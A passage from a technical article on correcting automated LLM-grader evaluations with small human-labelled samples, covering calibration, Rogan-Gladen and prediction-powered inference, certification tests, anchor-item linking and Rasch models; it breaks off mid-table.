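Using fewer bins, however, can hide errors that cancel within a bin. Suppose half the outputs in a bin have a prediction of 0.61 and a pass rate of 0.51, and the other half have a prediction of 0.69 and a pass rate of 0.79. Both groups are off by 0.10, but the bin's average prediction and pass rate are both 0.65, so its measured gap is zero. In the simulations of *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size. No number of bins removes the difficulty entirely, since *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*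 (2026) notes that no method can reliably estimate the squared calibration error from a finite sample without further assumptions.

A team can still check whether an ECE is surprisingly high by treating the predictions as true probabilities, generating thousands of sets of random labels from them, and calculating the ECE for each set. If the real ECE falls well inside the range of simulated ECEs, the labels give no evidence of miscalibration. With 60 labels, the difference between the average prediction and the pass rate is usually more informative than ECE.

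### What calibration cannot repair

Calibration doesn't fix a grader that ranks outputs in the wrong order. Adding a constant to the scores or fitting an increasing line keeps the outputs in the same order, and isotonic regression can change the order only by creating ties. In the comparison of 17 methods, the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

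*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) includes two graders that would predict human scores poorly even after their bias was removed. Llama 3 8B scored outputs 23.0 points too high on average and Qwen2.5 7B 9.5 points too high. Subtracting these amounts from their scores would remove the bias, but the scores correlated with the human ones at only 0.28 and 0.34. Even after the best linear correction, their typical errors would be only about 4% and 6% smaller than those from always predicting the average human score.

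Morandi suggests using the fitted slope as a warning sign, since a slope near zero means that no correction will help. This works, but the proposed threshold of 0.3 doesn't suit every grader, because the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the human standard deviation to the grader's. A grader whose scores are spread twice as widely as human scores would have a slope of 0.3 even at a correlation of 0.6. A grader that gives almost every output the same score could have a much steeper slope at a correlation of only 0.2. The correlation should therefore be reported with the slope.

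Calibration also can't add information that the graders' scores lack, and adding graders may not help. Mukherjee and colleagues tried to predict human scores from the combined scores of a group of graders. On questions about daily life, 55% of the variation in human scores remained unexplained for task quality, which has checkable requirements, and about 80% for two qualities that are more subjective. On the health advice, essentially all of the variation was unexplained. Some of the unexplained variation was disagreement among raters. Judging by how well the three raters of the daily-life answers agreed, this noise could account for about 27 of the 55 percentage points and 37 of the 80. The rest is variation that the raters shared but a linear combination of the graders' scores did not capture.

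Reducing that remainder requires information beyond the grader's final score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that expected scores, calculated from a grader's token probabilities, consistently worked better than its most likely scores. *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2026) trains regression models on the grader's written explanation as well as its score. These models have more parameters to estimate, so 60 labels are unlikely to be enough without strong shrinkage.

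A single calibration rule also fails when the grader's errors differ by kind of output. Suppose people accept 90% of short answers that score 8 but only 50% of long ones (invented figures). If half the labelled answers that score 8 are short, the rule gives every 8 a 70% chance of passing. That is correct on average, but 20 percentage points too low for short answers and 20 too high for long ones.

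Adding the relevant feature to the fit can correct this. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) first combines the grader's score with response length and then applies an isotonic fit, which improved the ranking of systems in its experiments. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) describes a model for testing which features explain the gap between graders and people. With 60 labels, a team can examine perhaps one such feature, preferably chosen before seeing the results.

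Matching the average human score can also make good systems harder to tell apart. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) calibrated three strict graders of medical diagnoses with isotonic fits to 330 expert-panel scores. This removed the average offset but pushed the scores towards the maximum of 5, compressing them into a narrower range.

Even a correct calibration rule holds only for outputs like the labelled ones. Suppose grader A, with the same sensitivity and specificity, assessed a system whose answers were good only half the time. An answer it passed would have a 79% chance of being good instead of 94%, and an answer it failed would have a 10% chance instead of 31%. Applying the old probabilities to this weaker system would lead to an estimate that about 67% of its answers are good, when only 50% are.

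## Correcting reported results for the grader's errors

Grader A passed 78% of the 2,000 answers in the running example, and grader B passed 98%. With that many verdicts, the usual 95% margins are only about 2 percentage points for A and 1 for B, but these margins are valid only if every verdict is right. Judging by the 60 labels, the true pass rate is near 80%, so grader B's narrow interval of 97% to 99% is almost certainly wrong. A team can use the labelled sample to correct the rate and give it a realistic margin.

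### How far off a raw pass rate is

A grader passes most of the good answers and some of the bad ones. Subtracting the true rate from the measured rate leaves the bias:

bias = (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate) − (1 − sensitivity) × true rate

The first part is the share of answers that the grader wrongly passes, and the second is the share that it wrongly fails. They cancel when the true rate equals

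(1 − specificity) / (2 − specificity − sensitivity)

For grader A this is 0.25/0.333 = 0.75, so grader A overstates pass rates below 75% and understates those above. Grader B wrongly failed none of the labelled answers, so it overstates every pass rate below 100%. Grading more answers doesn't reduce the bias, because the number of answers doesn't appear in the formula.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulates a grader with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9. Over 10,000 repetitions with 1,000 verdicts each, 95% intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never contained the true pass rate, except at the few true rates where false passes and false failures nearly cancelled.

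### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the measured-rate formula for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / J

Grader A's corrected rate is (0.78 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.667 = 0.795, and grader B's is (0.98 + 0.083 − 1) / 0.083 = 0.76. Both are close to 80%, but they differ greatly in precision. If p is the raw rate, θ the corrected rate, N the number of graded answers, and Se and Sp the sensitivity and specificity, then

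variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/bad labels + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/good labels] / J²

For grader A, the three terms in the brackets are 0.0001, 0.0007 and 0.0010, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the labels. Dividing their sum by J² = 0.44 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.063 and a 95% margin of 0.12. For grader B, J² is only 0.007 and the margin is 0.46, which gives an interval from 0.30 to above 1.

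*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adds one correct and one incorrect verdict per class when computing the interval, as it does for its pilot labels. Grader A's interval barely changes, from 0.67–0.92 to 0.66–0.93, but grader B's estimate moves from 0.76 to 0.99, which shows that it is very unreliable.

The 60 labels alone, with no grader, give 0.80 with a margin of 0.10. Correcting grader A's pass rate this way is therefore worse than ignoring the grader. The paper derives when the correction beats the labels alone. For a grader whose sensitivity and specificity both equal q, with plenty of labels and unlimited verdicts, the condition is

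true rate × (1 − true rate) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

q must be at least 0.85 at a true rate of 50%, 0.89 at 80%, and 0.96 at 95%. Grader A's error rates are too high at a true rate of 80%, and labelling more answers would not change that.

### Prediction-powered inference

Rogan-Gladen uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates. It ignores the fact that 48 of 60 randomly chosen answers passed, which is good evidence about the pass rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses that evidence by adding the average gap between people and the grader to the grader's overall mean:

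PPI estimate = grader's mean on all outputs + (human mean − grader's mean on labelled outputs)

For grader A this gives 0.78 + (0.80 − 0.783) = 0.797, and for grader B 0.98 + (0.80 − 0.983) = 0.797. If the labels are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is. The method also works for scores on a scale, whereas Rogan-Gladen requires categorical verdicts.

A bad grader can still make the estimate noisier than it would be using the labels alone. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) reports this in an analysis of deforestation. When the researchers used a cruder prediction model, PPI needed 40 labels to detect the effect, while the ordinary method, which uses only the labels, needed 35. PPI also needed more labels than the ordinary method in an analysis of proteins when there were too few unlabelled cases (869 compared with 652).

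PPI++ avoids this, at least in large samples, by giving the grader a weight w:

PPI++ estimate = human mean + w × (grader's mean on all outputs − grader's mean on labelled outputs)

With w = 0 the grader has no influence, and with w = 1 the result is ordinary PPI. The variance is smallest when w is the covariance between human and grader scores divided by the variance of the grader's scores. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this weight equals the share of good answers among those the grader passed minus the share among those it failed. Grader A's weight is 44/47 − 4/13 = 0.63. By chance, grader A passes a slightly larger share of the random sample than of the full set (78.3% against 78%), so PPI++ lowers the human pass rate from 0.80 to 0.798.

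The result is the same as averaging the recalibrated probabilities from the previous section over all 2,000 answers: 0.78 × 0.936 + 0.22 × 0.308 = 0.798. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for pass-or-fail verdicts no standard method has a smaller variance in large samples. For scores on a scale, a calibration curve can do better than a single weight. To use one, the team averages the calibrated scores over all outputs, then adds the average remaining error on the labelled ones.

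| Method | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |
| 60 labels alone | 0.80 ± 0.10 | 0.80 ± 0.10 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.80 ± 0.12 | 0.76 ± 0.46 |
| PPI | 0.80 ± 0.09 | 0.80 ± 0.10 |
| PPI++ | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.80 ± 0.10 |

All of these margins are large-sample approximations, so they are rough with only 12 bad answers.

### What a grader is worth in labels

The gain from PPI++ depends on the correlation between the grader's scores and the human labels. With n labels among N outputs, the effective number of labels is

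n / (1 − correlation² × (1 − n/N))

Grader A's squared correlation is 0.42, so its 60 labels are worth 60 / (1 − 0.42 × 0.97) = 101 labels. Grader B's squared correlation is 0.07, so its 60 labels are worth 64. Grading a million answers instead of 2,000 would raise grader A's equivalent number of labels only to 103.

At the pace of the programming study, labelling another 41 answers would take a little over an hour and a half. Building and checking a grader to save that much work makes little sense for a single estimate, but more if raters are expensive or the team will use the grader many times. The grader is equivalent to 41 extra labels only for estimating the average, and the team still has just 12 bad answers from which to estimate specificity.

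Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that if a grader is no more accurate than the system it grades, no correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. In the running example, the system is right on 80% of answers. A grader that was also right 80% of the time would have a squared correlation of at most 0.375 with the labels, which it would reach by catching every bad answer and wrongly failing a quarter of the good ones. With that grader, the 60 labels would give an estimate as precise as 94 labels would give alone.

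Grader A is right on 88% of answers, so the limit doesn't apply to it, but 101 is still less than double. The limit matters most for the newest systems, which may be better than any available grader. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings than the limit allows.

### When labels are very few

In large samples, PPI++ is at least as precise as the labels alone, but the team has to estimate its weight from the same few labels. Grader B's weight of 48/59 − 0/1 = 0.81 depends on the single answer that grader B failed. If that answer had been good and another one bad, the weight would have been 47/59 − 1/1 = −0.20. About 30% of random samples of 60 would contain no answer that grader B fails, which would leave the weight undefined.

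Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, measured how much this matters by estimating how often language models refuse a request, using over 50,000 prompts and answers with human labels. Each trial had 1,000 unlabelled answers and a small labelled sample. Compared with using the labels alone, PPI++ reduced the average error by about 30% for some models but increased it by up to 20% for others. They suspect that the cause is low variance in the automated labels, which was half as large in the failure they examined as in the success. The weight is calculated by dividing by that variance, so a grader that gives nearly every answer the same label magnifies any error in the estimated covariance.

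Their remedy is to add a penalty to the denominator:

w = covariance / (variance of grader scores + penalty)

A penalty of 0.05 would reduce grader A's weight from 0.63 to 0.49 but grader B's from 0.81 to 0.20. In the experiment, Eyre and Madras chose the penalty by cross-validation. This version and a second one, which fits an S-shaped curve to the grader's scores, each did about 10% better than the labels alone where PPI++ had done worse. The gains were largest at around 20 labels. With 60 labels and a grader like A, the choice of method makes little difference.

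### Random labels or labels from another system

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends Rogan-Gladen even though PPI is more precise, because Rogan-Gladen can reuse labels from a set of outputs with a different pass rate. Suppose the 60 labels are for the old system's answers, and the team now grades a new system whose true pass rate is 50% (invented data). If grader A's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it passes 58.3% of the new answers.

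- Rogan-Gladen gives (0.583 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.667 = 0.50, which is correct.
- PPI adds the old gap of 1.7 points and gives 0.60.
- PPI++ gives about 0.67, because it relies even more on the old labels' pass rate.

The average gap between human and grader scores depends on the mix of good and bad answers, while the grader's sensitivity and specificity do not. The paper confirms this with a simulation in which only the Rogan-Gladen estimator remained unbiased when the labelled sample's pass rate varied from 25% to 75% and the test set's stayed at 50%.

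Chen and colleagues emphasise precision instead. They prove that PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan-Gladen if the labels are a random sample of the outputs and the grader is imperfect. In their simulations with 2,000 outputs, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. For a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

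They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, in three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and another model. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 were the graders, and 10% of the votes served as labels. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen. The 41 to 49 labels alone would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide by the standard formula. The graders were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, so even the best correction could at most keep them from making the estimates worse.

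The two papers are consistent because they make different assumptions about where the labels come from. Chen and colleagues leave changes in the mix of outputs to future work. Rogan-Gladen's assumption that error rates are stable is often doubtful, as Fiedler's results on biology answers showed. If grader A's specificity fell to 0.50 on the new system, Rogan-Gladen would estimate the pass rate at 69% instead of 50%. The paper suggests estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, but 12 bad answers are too few to split into groups.

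Collecting new labels is usually better than reusing old ones. Reusing the 60 old labels with the Rogan-Gladen correction would give the new system's pass rate a margin of error of 0.20. Labelling 30 random answers from the new system would give a margin of 0.18 without assuming anything about the grader.

### Constrained maximum likelihood

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes a method that estimates the pass rate, sensitivity and specificity together by finding the values that make the human labels and the grader's verdicts most probable. Without further restrictions, this is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. The paper adds two limits that stop the error rates from taking implausible values when labels are scarce.

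The limits come from 75% credible intervals based on the labels. For grader A, they restrict specificity to between about 0.57 and 0.85, and sensitivity to between 0.85 and 0.95. The unrestricted estimates of 0.75 and 0.92 are inside these ranges, so the limits would change nothing. They would have more effect if there were fewer labels or if they came from a larger earlier study.

The method assumes that the labels are a random sample and that the error rates are the same for all outputs. It also accepts some bias in exchange for less variance, because a 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time. In the paper's experiments, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, which is like having 66 labels instead of 60. A version that groups outputs by the grader's confidence and estimates error rates for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%. Both figures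 are best cases, so a team with 60 labels loses little by using PPI++ instead.

### Certifying that a failure rate is low enough

Sometimes a team only needs to know whether a system fails less often than some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the Rogan-Gladen idea into a test for this. The steps are:

1. Choose the highest acceptable failure rate, such as 35%.
2. Calculate what share of answers the grader would fail at that rate. For grader A, this is 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 0.083 = 0.317.
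3. Subtract a safety margin for the uncertainty in the verdicts and in both error rates. For a 5% risk of certifying a system that is not good enough, the margin is 1.645 standard errors, or 0.085 here, which leaves 0.231.
4. Certify the system if the grader fails a smaller share than this. Grader A fails 22%, so the system passes.

The lowest limit the system could meet in this test is about 33%. It would be about 30% using the 60 labels alone and about 27% using PPI++. The paper acknowledges that the test has less power than PPI. However, the test lets a team see how each error rate affects the decision, which helps the team choose a grader.

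If the team knew grader A's error rates exactly, it could certify the system at a limit of about 23%. The paper calls the loss from estimating these rates the "Oracle Gap". The test assumes random labels and stable error rates. The paper claims that the risk of false certification is controlled in finite samples, but the safety margin uses a normal approximation, which is rough with 12 bad answers.

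### High agreement does not replace the correction

Many researchers report that a grader agrees well with people and then run ordinary significance tests on its scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated biased graders comparing equally good conditions, so any significant difference was a false finding. On rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, measured by either quadratic-weighted kappa or an intraclass correlation. The rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99. For pass-or-fail verdicts, false findings became less common as kappa rose, but the rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

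A small calculation with invented data explains this counterintuitive result. Two systems are equally good, and each has 500 answers. Human scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the grader gives the wordier system 0.2 points more. If the grader's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5, its scores correlate at 0.89 with the human ones, and a test finds a significant difference about 80% of the time. If that standard deviation is 2, the correlation drops to 0.45 and the test finds a difference only about 29% of the time. With less random error, the same bias is more likely to produce a significant difference. How often this happens with real graders depends on the size of their biases, which Arawjo had to choose for the simulation.

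A bias can also hide a real improvement. In a demonstration with synthetic data, new instructions for plainer prose raised the true quality of a writing tool's texts by 1.5 points out of 25. The grader gave longer texts higher scores, and the plainer texts were shorter. Its raw scores showed a difference of −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. Its agreement with people was 0.83 on 15 labelled texts per version. The PPI correction based on those labels gave a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

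Arawjo concludes that researchers should always correct, however high the agreement is. His Python package, evalstats, applies PPI to averages and to nine common significance tests. In simulations with random labels, the corrected tests kept false findings close to 5%. He offers these rules of thumb:

- Aim for a squared correlation of at least 0.4, where a label was worth about 1.6 labels on average. This corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6.
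- Below 0.2, drop the grader and analyse the labels alone. In the worst case he simulated at this level, a label was worth only 1.06.
- Collect at least 30 labels for each system or condition, and never use fewer than 15.

Grader A, at 0.42, narrowly passes the first mark, and grader B, at 0.07, fails the second. But with 60 labels, grader A's true squared correlation could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. The minimum of 15 is partly a judgment call. Arawjo says his simulations and the results of Eyre and Madras support it only loosely. At a 20% failure rate, 30 labels would include only about six bad answers, which is enough to correct an average but not to measure specificity. When a team compares systems, each system needs its own labels unless there is good reason to use the same correction for all of them.

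PPI can understate the margin of error when the grader matches every label in the sample. If a grader matches all 30 labels, PPI treats it as flawless, and with 2,000 verdicts the margin shrinks to about 0.02. But a grader that errs on nearly 10% of answers would match all 30 labels about 5% of the time. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled outputs per condition, one that the grader wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails. Under ordinary PPI, this raises the margin to about 0.09. The package doesn't add these outputs automatically, and a team that adds them should say so.

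Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals for samples of fewer than 100, because most versions were too narrow in his simulations. Martinon and colleagues, however, recommend them for small strata. Arawjo simulated plain averages and differences rather than stratified estimates, so his results don't settle the disagreement, but a team should not assume that a bootstrap interval is reliable for a small sample.

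### What to report

Arawjo's checklist for studies that combine human and automated grading covers:

- the grader's exact model version, prompt and settings
- how the team chose the outputs for labelling, including any departure from random sampling
- how the team built and validated the grader, and how it kept that data separate from the study data
- who the raters were, how well they agreed, and how the team combined their labels
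- the squared correlation between grader and human scores for each condition
- the correction method, the corrected result with its interval or p-value, and the effective number of labels

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the full table of errors and the number of missing verdicts belong on the list too. A reader can then recalculate the result with a different method and see how few bad outputs it rests on. For grader A, the core of the report could read:

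"Grader A passed 78% of 2,000 answers. After a PPI++ correction based on 60 randomly chosen human labels (48 pass, 12 fail), the estimated pass rate was 80%, with an approximate 95% interval of 72% to 88%. The grader's squared correlation with the human labels was 0.42, and the effective number of labels was 101."

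## Using anchor items to keep scores comparable

A corrected pass rate describes one system graded by one version of one grader. If the provider updates the model behind the grader, or the team rewords the rubric, next month's pass rate may change even if the answers are no better or worse. If the team replaces the system instead, the grader's error rates may change even though the grader is the same. Anchor items can reveal a change in the grader, but measuring how well it handles a new system's answers requires new labels.

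### How testing programmes use anchors

Suppose students averaged 60 on last year's exam and 65 on this year's. Either the students are better or the exam is easier. To find out which, testing programmes reuse some of last year's questions in this year's exam. If both groups do equally well on the shared questions, they are equally able, so the new exam is easier and 65 this year is worth about 60 last year. Programmes also add essays with agreed scores to a human rater's pile. The essays never change, so if the rater starts scoring them lower, the rater has become harsher.

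The same applies to an automated grader. Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that changes to the system can't affect outputs saved earlier, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the grader, which here includes its prompt and settings. The 60 labelled answers in the running example can serve as anchors. The team can add failures and borderline answers, because anchors for comparing versions don't have to be a random sample. The team should also score all the anchors with the old grader version before the provider withdraws it.

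A new grader doesn't require new human labels because, as Fiedler notes, the team can run it on the outputs people have already labelled. If the team can also regrade all 2,000 answers, it can repeat the PPI++ correction without converting scores. The team needs linking when the old outputs are lost or there are too many to regrade.

### Linking two versions by mean and spread

The usual simple link matches the mean and standard deviation of the two versions' scores on the same anchors:

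old-scale score = old mean + (old standard deviation / new standard deviation) × (new score − new mean)

Suppose 30 anchors averaged 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8 under the old version, and 3.9 with a standard deviation of 0.6 under the new one (invented data). A new score of 4.2 then corresponds to

3.6 + (0.8 / 0.6) × (4.2 − 3.9) = 4.0

With 30 anchors, the conversion is only approximate. If the two versions' scores correlate at 0.80, the 95% margin of error is about 0.2 points for a new score of 4.2. For a new score of 2.7, which converts to 2.0, the margin is about 0.4 points because few anchors lie that far from the mean.

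Suppose the new version gives nearly the same score to every anchor item, so that its anchor scores, averaged over several runs, have a standard deviation of only 0.1. The multiplier becomes 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. A random error of 0.1 in a new score then becomes 0.8 on the old scale, which is as large as the standard deviation of the old scores. The converted anchor scores would still have a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so a summary of them would look normal. The team should therefore check the new version's raw standard deviation and its correlation with the old version before converting any scores.

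### Changes that a link cannot undo

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested what happens when one version of a grader replaces another. They had old and new versions of three openly available models score machine-learning research proposals. The proposals included 48 anchors, some known to be sound or flawed, and a separate pool of ordinary proposals.

| Change of version | Shift on anchors, in standard deviations | Shift on the pool | Rank correlation between versions, pool |
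|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter (interval includes 0) | 0.51 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 |

The average shift is misleading for Mistral because the new version gave 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote a different, specific explanation for each proposal, so someone reading a few explanations would probably not have noticed the identical scores. Switching to the new version changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, but rerunning the same version already changed about 45% of them on average, so the old grader was not a very reliable basis for selection either.

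Although Gemma's average score shifted only slightly, the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. This may well be an improvement, since the new version also separated sound anchors from flawed ones much better than the old one did. But adjusting all scores by the same amount would be wrong for both groups.

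Zhang and Yang also fitted a straight-line link to 24 anchors and tested it on other proposals. It explained none of the average shift for Qwen, and for Gemma it made the error many times larger, partly because the old version had scored the anchors within a two-point range. Links fitted to 40 or more proposals drawn at random from the pool usually explained over three-quarters of Qwen's shift, but for Gemma even 80 were usually not enough. In both families, a line fitted to the whole pool explained under 8% of the differences between individual proposals. A link can therefore make averages comparable when the anchors resemble the outputs, but converted scores for single outputs are still unreliable.

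They propose three checks before a new version goes into use, in this order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the grader collapsed? | Over half of scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors are under 0.30 standard deviations apart | Reject the new version |
| Has the order changed? | The versions agree less with each other than either does with itself on a second run | Regrade the outputs or keep the old version |
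| Has the level changed? | Over 10% of outputs change sides at the cut-off | Calibrate on the anchors |

Zhang and Yang set these limits after seeing much of their data, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. On the pool, even Qwen met the condition for regrading, although they describe its change as mainly a shift in level. The limit of one half also makes no sense for pass-or-fail verdicts, since even a perfect grader in the running example would give 80% of answers the same verdict. The order of the questions is still sensible, because calibrating a collapsed grader is pointless.

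### Severity in the many-facet Rasch model

Linking every pair of versions separately becomes clumsy when there are several graders and rubric items. The many-facet Rasch model puts them all on one scale by modeling the log-odds of a higher score as output quality minus the sum of grader severity, rubric-item difficulty and a threshold.

If every output's quality and every grader's severity rose by one unit, the predicted scores would stay the same. The model therefore can't separate better outputs from a more lenient grader unless its scale is fixed. Setting the anchors' qualities to their values from an earlier analysis fixes the scale.

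Suppose an item is graded pass or fail, with no separate threshold, and the anchors' quality exceeds the item's difficulty by 1. A grader with a severity of 0 passes 73% of the anchors. A new version of the grader passes 88% of them, which corresponds to log-odds of 2, so its severity must be −1. If it also passes 88% of a new system's answers, the log-odds are again 2, and subtracting the grader's leniency of 1 leaves 1. The new answers are therefore no better than the anchors, and the apparent gain of 15 percentage points came from the change of grader.

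Researchers often don't hold any parameters fixed across analyses. For example, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits separate models to the human and automated raters. This works for comparing how each group behaves, but a severity of 0.5 in one model doesn't necessarily mean the same as 0.5 in the other.

The model also assumes that a grader is equally severe everywhere. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer the questions in two benchmarks and grade all the answers, including their own. The table shows each grader's average score across the five language models, minus the average for all five graders.

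| Grader | MT-Bench, general questions (1 to 10) | MindEval, mental health support (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.77 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.57 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.26 | +0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.66 | −0.23 |

Gemini was the most lenient grader on one benchmark and slightly strict on the other, so an estimate of its severity from general questions would have been wrong for mental health support. Severity also depended on which system wrote the answers. On MindEval, Claude scored its own answers 0.41 points above the panel average and every other system's answers below it.

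Zhu and colleagues had no human scores, so these figures are relative to the panel, and replacing one member would move the zero point. To deal with differences within the panel, they let the graders take turns. With five calls per MT-Bench question, this method picked a different top system from the full panel in 20% of repeated samples, compared with 51% when one randomly chosen grader scored everything.

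### What the fit statistics reveal

After fitting a Rasch model, analysts check how far the actual scores are from the predicted ones. Two common measures are

outfit = average of [(observed − expected)² / predicted variance]

infit = sum of (observed − expected)² / sum of predicted variances

Infit and outfit should both be close to 1. Outfit is very sensitive to isolated unexpected verdicts. If an anchor has a 95% chance of passing and the grader fails it, the squared standardized residual is 0.95² / (0.95 × 0.05) = 19. With 30 anchors, that verdict would add 19/30, or about 0.63, to outfit. It would add only about 0.16 to infit if the other anchors each had a 75% chance of passing.

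A high value means that the grader's scores conflict with the anchors' known quality, perhaps because the grader now penalises something it used to ignore. A low value means that the scores are more predictable than they would be under the model. A grader that has collapsed to giving nearly every output a 4 can produce a low value if all the anchors deserve about a 4, or a high value if one deserves a 1, so the anchors should cover the whole scale.

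Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, show how holding question difficulties fixed can locate a change, though they studied simulated survey answers rather than graders. They estimated the difficulty of 14 questions about digital skills from the answers of 6,245 Korean adults, then had a language model answer as 1,300 invented people. With the difficulties fixed at the human values, 12 questions had an infit below 0.70, the usual sign of answers that are too predictable. The other two, about scanning for malware, had infits of 1.46 and 1.78, above the limit of 1.30 that calls for a review.

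The researchers then tried partial anchoring. They kept the human thresholds between answer categories but re-estimated the difficulty of each question. Relative to the other questions, the two malware questions were 1.8 units harder than they were for people, and their infit fell to 0.73 and 1.08. Most of their misfit had therefore come from a change in difficulty. A team that changes graders could first hold everything fixed, then re-estimate one rubric item's difficulty and check whether the misfit disappears.

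When Song and Hong fitted the model to the simulated answers alone, the low infit values also disappeared, because the estimates had adapted to the unusual data. Internal consistency didn't reveal the problem either. It was about 0.94, almost the same as for people, although the language model chose the lowest category in under 0.5% of answers, compared with 14% to 21% for people.

Their samples were far larger than most anchor sets. With 30 verdicts, these statistics would fall outside 0.70 to 1.30 by chance about a quarter of the time. A team with so few anchors will learn more from reading the surprising verdicts than from the averages.

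### Shared rubric items as anchors

Rubric items can also provide the link, if the grader applies the same ones everywhere. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, used this to compare search results across queries. A language model first compares the documents found for one query with one another. This gives a detailed ranking, but a score of 2 on one query may mean something different on another. The model then answers the same five yes-or-no questions about every document, from "is it on the topic?" to "does it treat the topic in depth?" To put all the queries on one scale, the researchers fit the same kind of two-parameter item response model as *CalibratedRubric*, with documents in place of systems and the five questions in place of rubric items. A document's position on that scale is

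stretch × ranking score + shift

The five questions have the same difficulty and discrimination for all queries, but each query has its own stretch and shift. The method therefore in effect links queries by mean and spread, using the five questions as the common reference. The stretch varied about threefold between queries, which a shift alone would not have accounted for.

To test the result, 46 people graded documents without seeing the automated scores. Linking raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80. The order of documents within each query stayed the same, as the method guarantees.

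The human graders' questions were designed to resemble the rubric, which probably helped. Cohere, which sells two of the ranking systems compared, funded the study. The method also assumes the grader applies "does it answer the question directly?" equally strictly to every query. If the grader is more lenient about medical queries, the shared questions carry that leniency into the common scale, and only human labels would reveal it. Schmidt and colleagues didn't test whether the link holds when the grader changes.

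### Reusing one system's error rates for another

A team with labels for an old system may want to correct a new system's results with the same error rates. Fiedler calls this shared calibration. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity differ between the systems, the Rogan-Gladen estimate for the new one has a bias of

[true rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × change in specificity] / old J

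where each change is the new system's value minus the old one's. For the earlier example, in which grader A's specificity fell to 0.50 on the new system, this gives 0.5 × 0.25 / 0.667, or about 19 points. Dividing by J makes the same change more harmful with a poorer grader.

When two systems share the same error rates, the correction divides the raw difference between their scores by J, which enlarges the difference but can never change its sign. If the grader scores the wrong system higher, the correction makes the mistake look bigger. PPI has the same problem when it has to use another system's labels, because Fiedler proves that it then becomes the same estimator.

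Fiedler ran simulations in which one system was truly 5 points more accurate than another. In one series, the grader's J differed by a constant 0.05 between the systems while its overall level varied. The shared correction's intervals missed the true difference too often even at moderate J, and increasingly often as J fell. In the other series, J was 0.3 for one system and up to 0.6 for the other. At the largest gap, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each system produced intervals that contained the true difference close to the intended 95% of the time throughout.

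The real data came from MMLU-Pro, where every question has a known answer. Fiedler labelled a random third of the questions for calibration and estimated accuracy on the rest. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen 2.5 7B on 71.8%, a 4.8-point lead for Gemma, but both graders scored Qwen higher.

| Method | Gemma's lead according to Mistral Large, in points | Gemma's lead according to Gemma 4 31B |
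|---|---|---|
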